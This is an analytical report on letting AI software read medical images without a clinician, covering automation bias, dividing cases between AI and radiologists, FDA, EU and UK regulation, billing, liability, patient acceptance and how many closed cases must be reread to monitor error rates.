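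Readers may also do better than the software on cases unlike those it learned from. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that AI alone was not consistently better than experienced specialists, particularly when fractures were subtle or complex. The experiments tell us little about rare diseases. Agarwal and colleagues left out children and poor-quality images, and Anderson and colleagues say they would need a larger sample to judge the less common conditions. A reader who corrects few errors on average might still catch the unusual and dangerous ones, but a study of a few hundred ordinary cases cannot confirm that.

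### Why clinics may get different results

The Dratsch experiment used a simulated AI that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) warns against applying the experiment's figures directly to practice. Study sets also tend to contain far more disease than real screening does. For example, half of the women had cancer in the mammography experiment in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024).

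A radiologist checking a good program would see very few errors. At the rate in PRAIM's control group, someone who read 3,000 mammograms a year that the software had classed as normal would find a cancer about every 17 months. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare, so automation bias could be worse in a clinic than in an experiment. But a radiologist may also take more care with a real patient than in an experiment, where a mistake harms nobody.

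Clinicians might also learn when to trust a particular program. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro's review. Only ten included an experiment in which participants were told whether their answers were right. Humans and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback, and slightly worse when they didn't. Feedback was associated with a larger gain when the AI also explained its answers. The pattern is tentative because none of the experimenters deliberately varied feedback.

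Clinics often can't provide such feedback. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" result may learn of the mistake years later or never. Agreement between clinician and AI is a poor substitute. In 102,059 virtual visits covered by the teleconsultation review, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time, but they had already seen the list, so their agreement may reflect its influence rather than its accuracy.

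Dratsch told RSNA that showing readers the AI's probability for each result and making them feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. In Vaccaro's analysis, however, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

### Dividing the cases or reading them all

A machine's error rate varies with its score, so a hospital can apply the overread formula separately to high-confidence and low-confidence results. Suppose the machine with 200 errors in 10,000 cases reports 6,000 results with high confidence and 4,000 with low confidence. As before, the reader corrects half of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct results.

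| | Confident results | Doubtful results | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine's errors | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Errors the reader corrects | 3 | 97 | 100 |
| Errors the reader adds | 60 | 38 | 98 |

If the reader checks every case, 198 errors remain. If the reader checks only the doubtful cases, 141 remain, after 4,000 readings instead of 10,000. But if the confident results are all normal reports, leaving them unread avoids 60 false alarms and misses three diseases that the reader would have caught. A hospital that considers one missed disease worse than 20 false alarms should still read them, unless the reading time could do more good elsewhere.

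Agarwal and colleagues estimated the best way to divide cases between AI and radiologists for one finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. By their estimate, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. Even if a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should handle only about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI should decide the rest.

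Withholding the prediction may not suit every program, because in PRAIM and the Spanish trial AITIC, the extra cancers came from mammograms that radiologists read with the software's help. There is also little direct evidence on dividing the work. Only three of Vaccaro's 106 experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish a benefit.

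When a radiologist and an AI both read every case, the radiologist must attend to many that need no correction. PRAIM's radiologists read mammograms labelled normal more quickly, but this still took time. Dividing the cases between the AI and the radiologist frees that time for doubtful images, where there are more errors to find. However, a day of only difficult cases may be more tiring, and radiologists may lose practice in recognising what is normal.

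In joint reading, a named person is responsible for each result, even if that person relied on the software and had little chance of noticing its mistake. When a hospital divides the cases between the radiologist and the software, the radiologist is responsible only for the images they read. Responsibility for the other cases has to rest with whoever supplied the software, chose its operating point and agreed to leave those images unread.

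## How regulators allowed or refused it

On 11 April 2018, the FDA allowed IDx's software to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading the photographs, 89 days after the company applied. The agency appears never to have allowed software to report an X-ray without a clinician reading it. In Europe, independent certification bodies have allowed this for chest X-rays and mammograms, but specialists in Britain interpret the country's radiation law as forbidding it.

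### How the FDA weighed IDx-DR

A new type of medical device in the United States normally starts in Class III, the highest-risk class, and needs the FDA's most demanding review. AutoPap went through that review in the 1990s. Under the De Novo pathway, the FDA can instead place a new device in Class II if requirements written for that type of device, called "special controls", would keep its risks acceptable. The FDA concluded that special controls would do so for IDx-DR, according to the agency's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces.

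Although the FDA placed the software in Class II, it required IDx to supply the documentation for software of "major" concern, the top level, at which a flaw could lead to death or serious injury.

The FDA identified three risks: missed disease, false alarms, and staff submitting unusable photographs. It weighed them against the benefit of testing more people in primary care, early enough for treatment to save their sight. It accepted the risk of missed disease partly because the disease progresses slowly and repeat tests could catch it later. The application contained no information about what patients thought of this trade-off.

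The FDA's reasoning depends on who takes the test. A year's delay is more dangerous for someone whose vision is already blurred than for someone with no symptoms. By limiting the test to people without symptoms or a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, the FDA excluded many of those whom a false negative could hurt most. It also restricted the software to one camera model and to prescription use. A physician should review the result and advise the patient, but need not look at the photographs.

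The special controls apply to every later device of this type. The table shows how IDx met them.

| Special control | What IDx provided |
|---|---|
| Accuracy figures for each result, under the expected conditions of use | A trial of 900 people in primary care |
| A test of variation between operators and cameras | Ten examinations each of 24 people, with three operators and two cameras |
| A training programme | One four-hour session, with no further training during the trial |
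| A test of whether trained staff can use the device | Usable photographs of 96% of people, against a target of 80% |
| A protocol for software changes | Criteria for deciding which changes need a new FDA review |
| Labelling with warnings | Warnings about image quality, follow-up care and other diseases |

None of these controls sets a minimum accuracy. The targets IDx and the FDA agreed on applied only to IDx's own trial. The regulation also covers software for retinal diseases in general, so in principle it could allow tests for other eye conditions.

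### Later eye devices and software updates

Later companies could use the 510(k) route, in which the FDA clears a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, but it can work differently if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and it is at least as safe and effective. EyeArt could therefore report on each eye separately, and AEYE-DS could use one photograph per eye instead of two, though both makers still had to supply accuracy data.

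A software update may need much less new evidence than the original device. In 2022 the FDA cleared version 2.3 of IDx-DR, which had a new image quality check. The company measured the new version's accuracy on stored photographs from the original trial, without recruiting new patients. Innolitics reproduces the results.

| | Original version | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
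| Specificity | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| People with a result from the first photographs, without drops | 533 of 850 (62.7%) | 552 of 850 (64.9%) |
| People with a result from the final photographs | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| People with the disease who got no result | 5 of 203 | 8 of 203 |

Rerunning the trial's photographs takes little work and allows a fair comparison, because both versions analyse the same eyes and are checked against the same reference standard. The two versions were about equally accurate on these photographs.

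The method works less well for testing a new quality check, because the check affects which photographs operators take. In the trial, operators stopped when the old check accepted their photographs. With the new one, they would have stopped earlier for some people and tried again for others, so the stored photographs cannot show exactly how many people would get a result. The company tested the new version separately with inexperienced operators, but only under simulated conditions.

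Reusing the same photographs also gives a developer more chances to fit the software to them, even unintentionally. Photographs from 2017 cannot show whether patients or clinic practice have changed since. Eyenuk used the same method for EyeArt 2.2.0, so these limits apply to more than one company's updates.

### Why American radiology keeps a reader

The FDA's main categories of radiology AI cover software that helps a clinician read scans, for example by marking suspicious areas or moving urgent scans up the queue. A new product can cite an earlier one in its category. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025.

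Software that closes cases without a clinician reading them has a different purpose from these products, so its maker could not simply claim equivalence to them. The maker would probably need to file its own De Novo application and run a trial of the software working alone, as IDx did.

IDx's arguments would be harder to make for chest X-rays. Some diseases visible on a chest X-ray can kill within days, and many patients are not due for another X-ray the next year. Screening mammograms are more like IDx's eye test, because women return for them regularly. But radiologists in the United States already read these mammograms, so software that reported results without them would save their time but would not get more women tested.

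Radiologists' organisations have also opposed the change. In 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA to wait, and their request specifically included software that identifies normal examinations. According to AuntMinnie, they argued that nobody had research-based criteria for showing that such software would work at different hospitals. The ACR still argues that radiologists make AI safer because they can interpret the images without it.

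The FDA has questioned how well radiologists can catch software errors. In October 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt several kinds of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The company argued that radiologists would readily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. The FDA rejected this argument in April 2026, noting that a radiologist may not know whether the software is right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis, and that it often takes a biopsy to determine whether a suspicious mammogram shows cancer.

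The FDA also noted that over several years it had put every application in one product category on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those companies already had a similar product on the market. So the FDA requires both its own review and a reader. The refusal makes an unread system harder to justify, because nobody would be looking at the images when its performance changed. But it also weakens the claim that a radiologist's presence makes assistive software safe.

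### Draft reports and the January 2026 guidance

Software that drafts the report is the closest American radiology has come to removing the clinician who reads the images. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that First Read had received the FDA's breakthrough designation for drafting text from chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation does not permit Aidoc to sell First Read, and a clinician would still give final approval to the reports it drafts.

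Some software for clinicians needs no FDA authorisation at all. Congress exempted certain decision-support programs in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The final version of 29 January replaced one issued on 6 January. A program must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image or a signal such as an ECG.
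- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads X-rays autonomously fails the first condition, however accurate it is. It also fails the last two, because nobody reviews the image before the result becomes final. The FDA's definition of a medical image includes skin photographs and pictures that people took for another purpose but later submitted for diagnosis.

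The guidance loosens the rules for other software. According to Mondaq, the 2022 version required an exempt program to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions.

Under the exemption, a program can turn a radiologist's own findings into a draft summary with a recommendation without being regulated as a device. A program that detects abnormalities in the image, as First Read does, is still a regulated device. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, so an online service that sold X-ray readings to consumers would still be subject to FDA oversight.

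The FDA may eventually give more weight to checks after a product goes on sale. In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, it asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Innolitics. Four months earlier, the agency had cited the limits of such monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's petition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers.

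### European certificates and the evidence behind them

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts diagnostic software in Class IIb if a decision based on its output could seriously worsen someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. By that wording, it is hard to see why DERM is in Class III but ChestLink and Vara's mammogram software are in Class IIb, since a missed melanoma and a missed breast cancer can both be fatal.

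The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's procedures and examines its technical documents, including the clinical evidence for the intended use. If it is satisfied, it issues the certificate that the manufacturer needs for the CE mark.

Outsiders see little of that evidence. The maker of a Class III device must publish a summary of its safety and clinical performance, but the maker of Class IIb software does not have to. Anyone can work out from the FDA's summary of IDx-DR that the software missed 25 people with disease. Vara's announcement of its certificate gives no such figure. A hospital cannot tell from the certificate whether the notified body saw good evidence.

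A certificate also does not settle whether a doctor must read the image. The EU's 2013 radiation safety directive gives a practitioner clinical responsibility for each medical exposure to radiation, including evaluating its outcome. Countries could disagree about whether a doctor can take responsibility for a report that nobody checked. This may be why the hospital in Leiden still has doctors validate the X-rays ChestLink clears.

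### Whether monitoring counts as human oversight

The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment as high-risk, and Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a device must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, guard against automation bias, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system.

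These duties have not started. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so Article 14 may not immediately apply to today's versions of ChestLink and Vara's software.

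When the Act's oversight requirement does apply, a company could argue that monitoring the whole system is enough. The wording gives this argument some support. Oversight has to suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, and the Act requires people to verify each result only for certain uses of biometric identification, such as matching faces. Legislators could have written a similar rule requiring a doctor to verify every diagnosis.

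But Article 14 also refers to a person's ability to override the output "in any particular situation". Monitoring gives nobody a reason to override the result for one woman whose mammogram the software has wrongly called normal. Suppose the software reports 50,000 mammograms as normal without a radiologist reading them and misses nine cancers, as PRAIM's figures suggest. If radiologists then read a random 5%, there is a 63% chance that the sample will include none of the nine. Even if the software deteriorated and missed 36 cancers, the sample would include only about two on average.

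Monitoring can still reveal a sudden fault, for instance if the software suddenly closes a larger share of mammograms after a clinic changes its equipment. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, can then return the site to human reading. This oversight of the software may satisfy Article 14, but it does not give every patient a chance of having an error corrected, as a second look at each image does.

### British radiation law

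In Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, govern medical X-rays. Each examination must have an identified referrer who requests it, practitioner who justifies the exposure, and operator who carries out practical tasks. Someone must also record a clinical evaluation of the result.

Nash and colleagues write that reporting an X-ray is currently illegal unless a human operator is the final signatory. An operator is a trained person whom the employer has authorised to do the task, and software cannot be one. The evaluation of the X-ray must also cover what the result means for the patient.

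This interpretation is based on guidance from the Care Quality Commission, which enforces the regulations in England, rather than on a court ruling. A hospital could perhaps argue that an operator who sets up and supervises the software has evaluated its results, but that operator would be recording an evaluation of an image they had not seen. In April 2026, Nash and colleagues called for regulators, professionals and companies to agree on the safety thresholds that would justify amending the regulations.

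IR(ME)R applies to chest X-rays and mammograms because both use radiation. It does not apply to photographs of the retina or skin, so it does not prevent hospitals from letting DERM discharge patients.

### Article 22 and automated diagnosis

Data protection law applies to all of these systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Nash and colleagues think a clinical diagnosis is such a decision, so hospitals would have to let patients opt out and keep a radiologist available for those who did. In a survey they cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI, so many patients could opt out.

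In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The court rejected an argument similar to one a hospital might make, that the software only supplies a report and the patient's doctor makes the decision. A family doctor who receives a normal X-ray report and has no other reading to consult may rely on it as heavily as such a lender relies on a credit score.

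Nash and colleagues describe the original Article 22, which still applies in the EU. In Britain, provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. They give organisations more freedom to automate decisions, but keep tighter limits on significant decisions that use health data. Such decisions usually require either the patient's explicit consent or a basis in law together with a substantial public interest. The patient must also be able to contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

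These rights help most when a patient suspects a mistake, and patients who get a wrong "normal" result are unlikely to suspect one. Asking for consent before the test is therefore more useful than offering a review afterwards, because it lets the patient choose a human reader from the start.

### The safeguard each regulator relied on

| Decision | Main safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
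| FDA, diabetic eye tests | A trial of the software alone, in a narrow group of patients who should return for testing | A patient with missed disease may not return |
| FDA, radiology software | A clinician who reads the image, after the agency has reviewed the software | The clinician may accept the software's error |
| EU, ChestLink and Vara | A notified body's assessment, for normal reports only | Outsiders cannot check the evidence behind the certificate |
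| UK, X-rays | A trained person's evaluation of each image | The person may sign without looking closely |

The FDA published the error counts for eye screening and its reasons for accepting them, so its decision to allow results without a clinician's reading is the easiest to judge. Britain's rule for X-rays protects each patient most directly, but it applies however rarely the software misses disease. An English hospital may discharge a patient with a suspicious mole on DERM's reading alone, but it may not let software issue the final report on a healthy person's chest X-ray.

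## Payment, liability and the choices of clinics and hospitals

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, but American clinics had no specific billing code for an eye test read only by software until January 2021. By June 2023, a database holding about 40% of the country's insurance claims contained only 15,097 claims for such tests. A clinic that may legally use the software still needs a camera, staff to run it, enough income to cover the cost, and some idea of who is liable for a mistake.

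### What insurers pay for the eye test

Clinics bill for the test under CPT code 92229. Noridian, a regional contractor for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, describes the service as "point-of-care autonomous analysis and report". At first, the contractors set their own prices. Several paid $54.51, the rate the American Academy of Ophthalmology had recommended, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio paid less. In 2021 Medicare set a national rate of $45.36.

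Clinics can also send retinal photographs to a person elsewhere to read. The table compares the software's payment rate with 2019 payments for older services, as reported in Retinal Physician.

| Code | Service | Approximate payment |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff read the photographs remotely | $16 (2019) |
| 92228 | A physician reads them remotely | $37 (2019) |
| 92250 | Retinal photography in general | $52 (2019) |
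| 92229 | Software reads them | $45.36 (2021) |

Medicare's rate for the software is in the same range as its payments for human reading. Private insurers pay more for the software, with a median negotiated rate of $127.81. But the clinic also has to pay the software company, usually through a subscription or licence, according to Norman's *As AI eye exams prove their worth, lessons for future tech emerge*.

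If the camera, licence and staff time cost a clinic $20,000 a year, it would need 441 tests a year to break even at Medicare's rate, or 157 at the private rate. A small practice may not have 441 eligible patients. Medicaid pays many community health centres a fixed amount per visit, so testing a patient who has come about something else may bring in no extra money.

Quality scores give clinics another reason to offer the test. The National Committee for Quality Assurance compares health plans using a set of measures called HEDIS, one of which is the share of people with diabetes who have had an eye examination. According to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, the committee changed its wording so that an autonomous AI examination counts. The American Diabetes Association also accepted such tests in its 2020 care standards. Retinal Physician reports that AEYE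 Health now promotes both the billing code and the HEDIS measure when it markets its software to hospitals. But the measure counts examinations, so a clinic can get credit for a patient who tests positive and never sees a specialist.

### How many tests clinics billed

The count of 15,097 comes from *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which searched 16 billion claims from January 2015 to June 2023. If the database held 40% of these tests too, the national total would be about 38,000 over 29 months. This estimate is rough because most of the claims came from commercial insurance and few came from older people covered by Medicare. For comparison, about 9.6 million Americans have diabetic retinopathy, according to KFF Health News.

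Only one of the 16 AI procedures that Wu and colleagues identified had more claims than the eye test. This procedure, which calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans, had 67,306 claims. Medicare paid $930.34 per test, about 20 times the rate for the eye test. The higher payment may have increased its use, but its billing code had also existed for three years longer.

Use of the eye test was growing quickly when the count ended, and newer national totals are hard to find. Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, describes a later study in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that used a database of more than 107 million patients. Ophthalmology Times reports that fewer than 5% of the patients with diabetes had any eye imaging for retinopathy, and that AI screening accounted for very little of it. The 5% probably leaves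 out patients whose eye doctor examined the retina without taking a picture.

The number of clinics with the software is a poor guide to how many patients have the test. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. If 38,000 tests over 29 months had been spread across only 300 clinics, each would have done about one a week, far too few to cover the costs in the example above.

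The need for a human reader may not have been the main obstacle. Retinal Physician cites another claims database in which providers outside eye care billed the three older codes only 33,392 times in 2020. Few clinics took these photographs, even though people were available to read them. The camera, space and staff time cost the same whether a person or software reads the photographs.

### Who answers for a wrong negative result

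Suppose a woman with diabetes receives a negative result although her retinal photographs show retinopathy, and she loses some of her sight because treatment is delayed. Her family doctor had only the software's reading of the photographs. Her lawyer could argue that the software company, the clinic or the doctor should pay.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for its eye test in its contracts with clinics, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an "exceptional arrangement". Accepting liability makes the test easier for clinics to adopt. But patients aren't parties to these contracts, which don't establish that a particular missed diagnosis entitles a patient to compensation.

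The American Medical Association holds that the makers of autonomous systems should be liable for them. On 9 November 2026 its delegates adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also seeks legal protection for doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice.

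A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis may be unable to show that the software was defective. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it had missed about one in eight people with the disease it screens for in its main trial. If the software misses another patient while performing as well as it did in that trial, a court may find no defect. If the doctor was not negligent either, the patient may get no compensation.

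Other mistakes are easier to assign. On 13 October the AMA published a governance framework for AI that carries out clinical tasks itself. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, explains that it bases accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but applying it to the eye test might give these answers:

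| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The software missed disease in a clear photograph | The maker |
| Staff tested someone with blurred vision, whom the label excludes | The clinic |
| The photographs were ungradable and nobody arranged a referral | The clinic |
| The doctor did not tell the patient about a positive result | The doctor |

A contract can override this division. Some vendors' contracts contain indemnification clauses, under which the customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses. On 29 October, the AMA criticised such clauses in a second document, which divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but its argument is strong for results that no clinician has read,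 because the doctor had no chance to see the error.

Courts have not settled who is liable for errors in AI results that no clinician reads. Nash and colleagues write that the instructions for commercial radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every resulting decision, which is hard to apply when no professional makes one. Some people think the manufacturer should be liable, and others think the hospital that chose to use the software should be.

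In the United States, Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, the same day the AMA released its liability document. The bill would require a public meeting to recommend how to divide liability, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a payment route for AI tools. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, so another senator would probably have to take up the bill.

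### The October dispute over generative AI

The FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers asked the agency to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

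In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports ranking devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do. But it warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

The FDA can require a company to test its software and monitor it after sale, but courts and legislatures decide who compensates an injured patient, so the FDA can give the providers only part of what they want. The dispute also concerns generative devices, which produce variable outputs such as text. The eye tests classify photographs, so new FDA rules for generative AI might not cover them.

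### Backlogs, shortages and the Katz proposal

Unlike primary care clinics, hospitals already take the images but struggle to get them read. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and that the shortfall could reach 40% by 2028. About 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

Reporting normal chest X-rays automatically would clear only a small part of the national backlog. In Birmingham, ChestLink could have closed about 12% of cases. Even if every X-ray in the backlog were of the chest, closing 12% would remove about 40,000 and leave 290,000. The benefit could be larger over time, because a backlog grows only when requests arrive faster than staff can read them, and having 12% fewer X-rays to read might be enough to stop the growth.

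The other attraction is saving money. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health and Hospitals, the city's public system of 11 hospitals, told a *Crain's New York Business* panel that hospitals could "replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. He proposed that radiologists read only the screening mammograms that software flags as abnormal, which he said would bring "major savings". Radiology Business reported his remarks, and Futurism relayed them from that report.

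Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". He said Katz's comments proved that confidently uninformed administrators are a danger to patients, and he accused hospitals of being willing to cut costs at patients' expense whenever the law allows.

Both men went further than the evidence. No study appears to have tried what Katz proposed without radiologists also reading every mammogram. The estimate from PRAIM does not support Suhail's prediction of immediate deaths. It suggests that software would miss about nine cancers if it closed half of 100,000 mammograms, although the delay could harm some of those women.

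The savings may also be smaller than Katz implied. American hospitals usually have one radiologist read each mammogram instead of two, so letting software report 50,000 mammograms without a radiologist would save only about 540 hours at the reading speed in PRAIM, roughly a third of one radiologist's working year. American radiologists may take longer, particularly with three-dimensional images, which would increase the time saved. But the hospital would have to pay for the software and might lose the fee that insurers pay for a radiologist's interpretation.

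Futurism also cites a Stanford study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which general AI models scored well on chest X-ray tests without receiving any images. This is a serious warning about using such models for diagnosis, but it has little bearing on Vara's software or ChestLink, which researchers have tested on real images with known findings. A hospital could still confuse the two kinds of product.

### What remains for radiologists and trainees

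If software takes the easy cases, radiologists may be left with a tiring list of subtle and complex ones. Nash and colleagues fear that this could lead to more errors. They also worry that radiologists who rarely see normal X-rays will become less confident about calling one normal, and might start to see disease where there is none. Trainees also need to see normal images, because recognising one can be harder than spotting an abnormality.

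These effects would depend on how many cases the software closed, and Nash and colleagues cite no measurements of them. In Copenhagen, ChestLink would have reduced the share of normal X-rays on the radiologists' list only from 28% to 22%. At the visa centres in the United Arab Emirates, software classed 72% of X-rays as normal, but about 95% of the rest would still have been normal because so few applicants were ill. Radiologists would therefore still have normal X-rays to read, but they would lose the most obviously normal ones, which may be the most useful for a beginner.

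Hospitals could schedule more breaks, or return a random selection of the closed cases to radiologists' lists. Trainees could study collections of normal X-rays or write second reports on images the software has cleared. Each measure uses some of the time the software saves, so a hospital should subtract that time from the savings before deciding whether the purchase is worthwhile.

### Whether patients accept it

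In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. This is weak evidence about patients' views. Nash and colleagues attribute the survey to Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, but their reference is to a 2023 article in an American journal, *Patient perspectives on artificial intelligence in radiology*. They do not state who answered the survey, how many people took part or how it described autonomous AI. The respondents could have been patients, members of the public or radiologists, so a hospital cannot use the 5% to predict how many patients would refuse a report that no clinician had read.

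People who have had an autonomous test may be more willing to accept one. Most of the young people who took the eye test in ACCESS, the Baltimore trial, said they would probably choose it again. But they had agreed to join a trial, and the software spared them a separate appointment, whereas a patient whose X-ray would otherwise go to a radiologist gains only a faster report.

A patient's choice also depends on the wait. Someone who would otherwise prefer a radiologist might accept a software report today if the radiologist's report would take more than 30 days. A survey could ask patients to choose between the two, given the wait and error rate for each.

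## Monitoring results that nobody reads, and the safety record

A hospital can tell a patient how long a radiologist's report will take, but it needs someone to check its closed cases for errors to know how often they are wrong.

Otherwise, an error is discovered only if the patient falls ill and sees a doctor again, and the doctor connects the illness with the earlier result. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe an error discovered this way. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, which calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the earlier result was wrong. HeartFlow blamed a human analyst, so this was not an autonomous result, but a disease missed in a closed case would be discovered in much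 the same way.

Radiology departments usually check their work with discrepancy audits, which look for disagreements between a radiologist's report and a later reading. Nash and colleagues point out that these audits can't be done once radiologists stop reporting the images. The software still needs checking after a good trial result, because its performance can drift when the patients, scanners or diagnostic criteria change.

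### Testing while people still read every image

A hospital can measure how often the software makes errors before letting it close any cases. In the Birmingham study of ChestLink, researchers compared the software with existing reports and found 15 clinically significant errors among about 9,800 X-rays that the software could have closed, according to AuntMinnie. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 400.

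The comparison took relatively little work because clinicians had already reported every X-ray. If the hospital let ChestLink close cases, those X-rays would have no human report, and nobody could repeat the comparison on them. Birmingham does have someone responsible for such checks. Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the study, is the hospital's medical algorithmic audit lead, according to Oxipit's *Dr. Aditya Kale*.

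In a silent trial, the software analyses new images but its results do not affect anyone's care. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used this design at several centres. A silent trial tests the software on a hospital's current patients and scanners, which old X-rays may not represent.

A hospital may need to test its AI again after an update. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises particular vigilance after changes to the software, scanners or image processing. Since October 2024, British rules have required hospitals to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it. To test an update, a hospital could run both versions on the same X-rays and have radiologists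 read those that only the new version would report without a clinician.

### How many closed cases a person must reread

Once the software is closing cases, radiologists can reread a random sample of them, as Nash and colleagues propose. If a share p of closed cases are wrong, the chance that all n cases in the sample are correct is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper limit on the error rate if the sample has no errors. So the error rate is probably below 1 in 100 if radiologists find no errors in 300 cases, and probably below 1 in 1,000 if they find none in 3,000.

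Rereading 3,000 X-rays can take a long time. At the hospital in Leiden, ChestLink could clear roughly 4,000 chest X-rays a year. If the hospital closed those cases and reread 5% of them, it would reread about 200 a year and need about 15 years to reach 3,000.

Each error the readers find increases the number of cases they need to check.

| Errors found in the sample | Cases needed to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000 |
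|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

Even good software will often fail the 3,000-case test. If the true error rate is 1 in 2,000, a sample of 3,000 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would have to reread about 19,000 cases.

The most serious errors are the hardest to measure because they are the rarest. In Birmingham, a random 5% sample of the X-rays ChestLink classed as normal would have included, on average, about 21 of its 426 disagreements with clinicians and less than one of the 15 significant errors. The sample would have had a 46% chance of missing all 15.

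Breast screening needs even larger samples. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms that Vara's software had labelled normal, or about 1 in 5,800. To show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, radiologists would have to read 15,000 such mammograms without finding a cancer. At PRAIM's rate, they would have only an 8% chance of finding none.

These calculations assume that the radiologist rereading the images finds every error. If the radiologist finds only half of the cancers the software missed, the department needs twice as many readings. The radiologist should also not know that the software called the image normal. The department could hide this by mixing the sample into its ordinary reading list.

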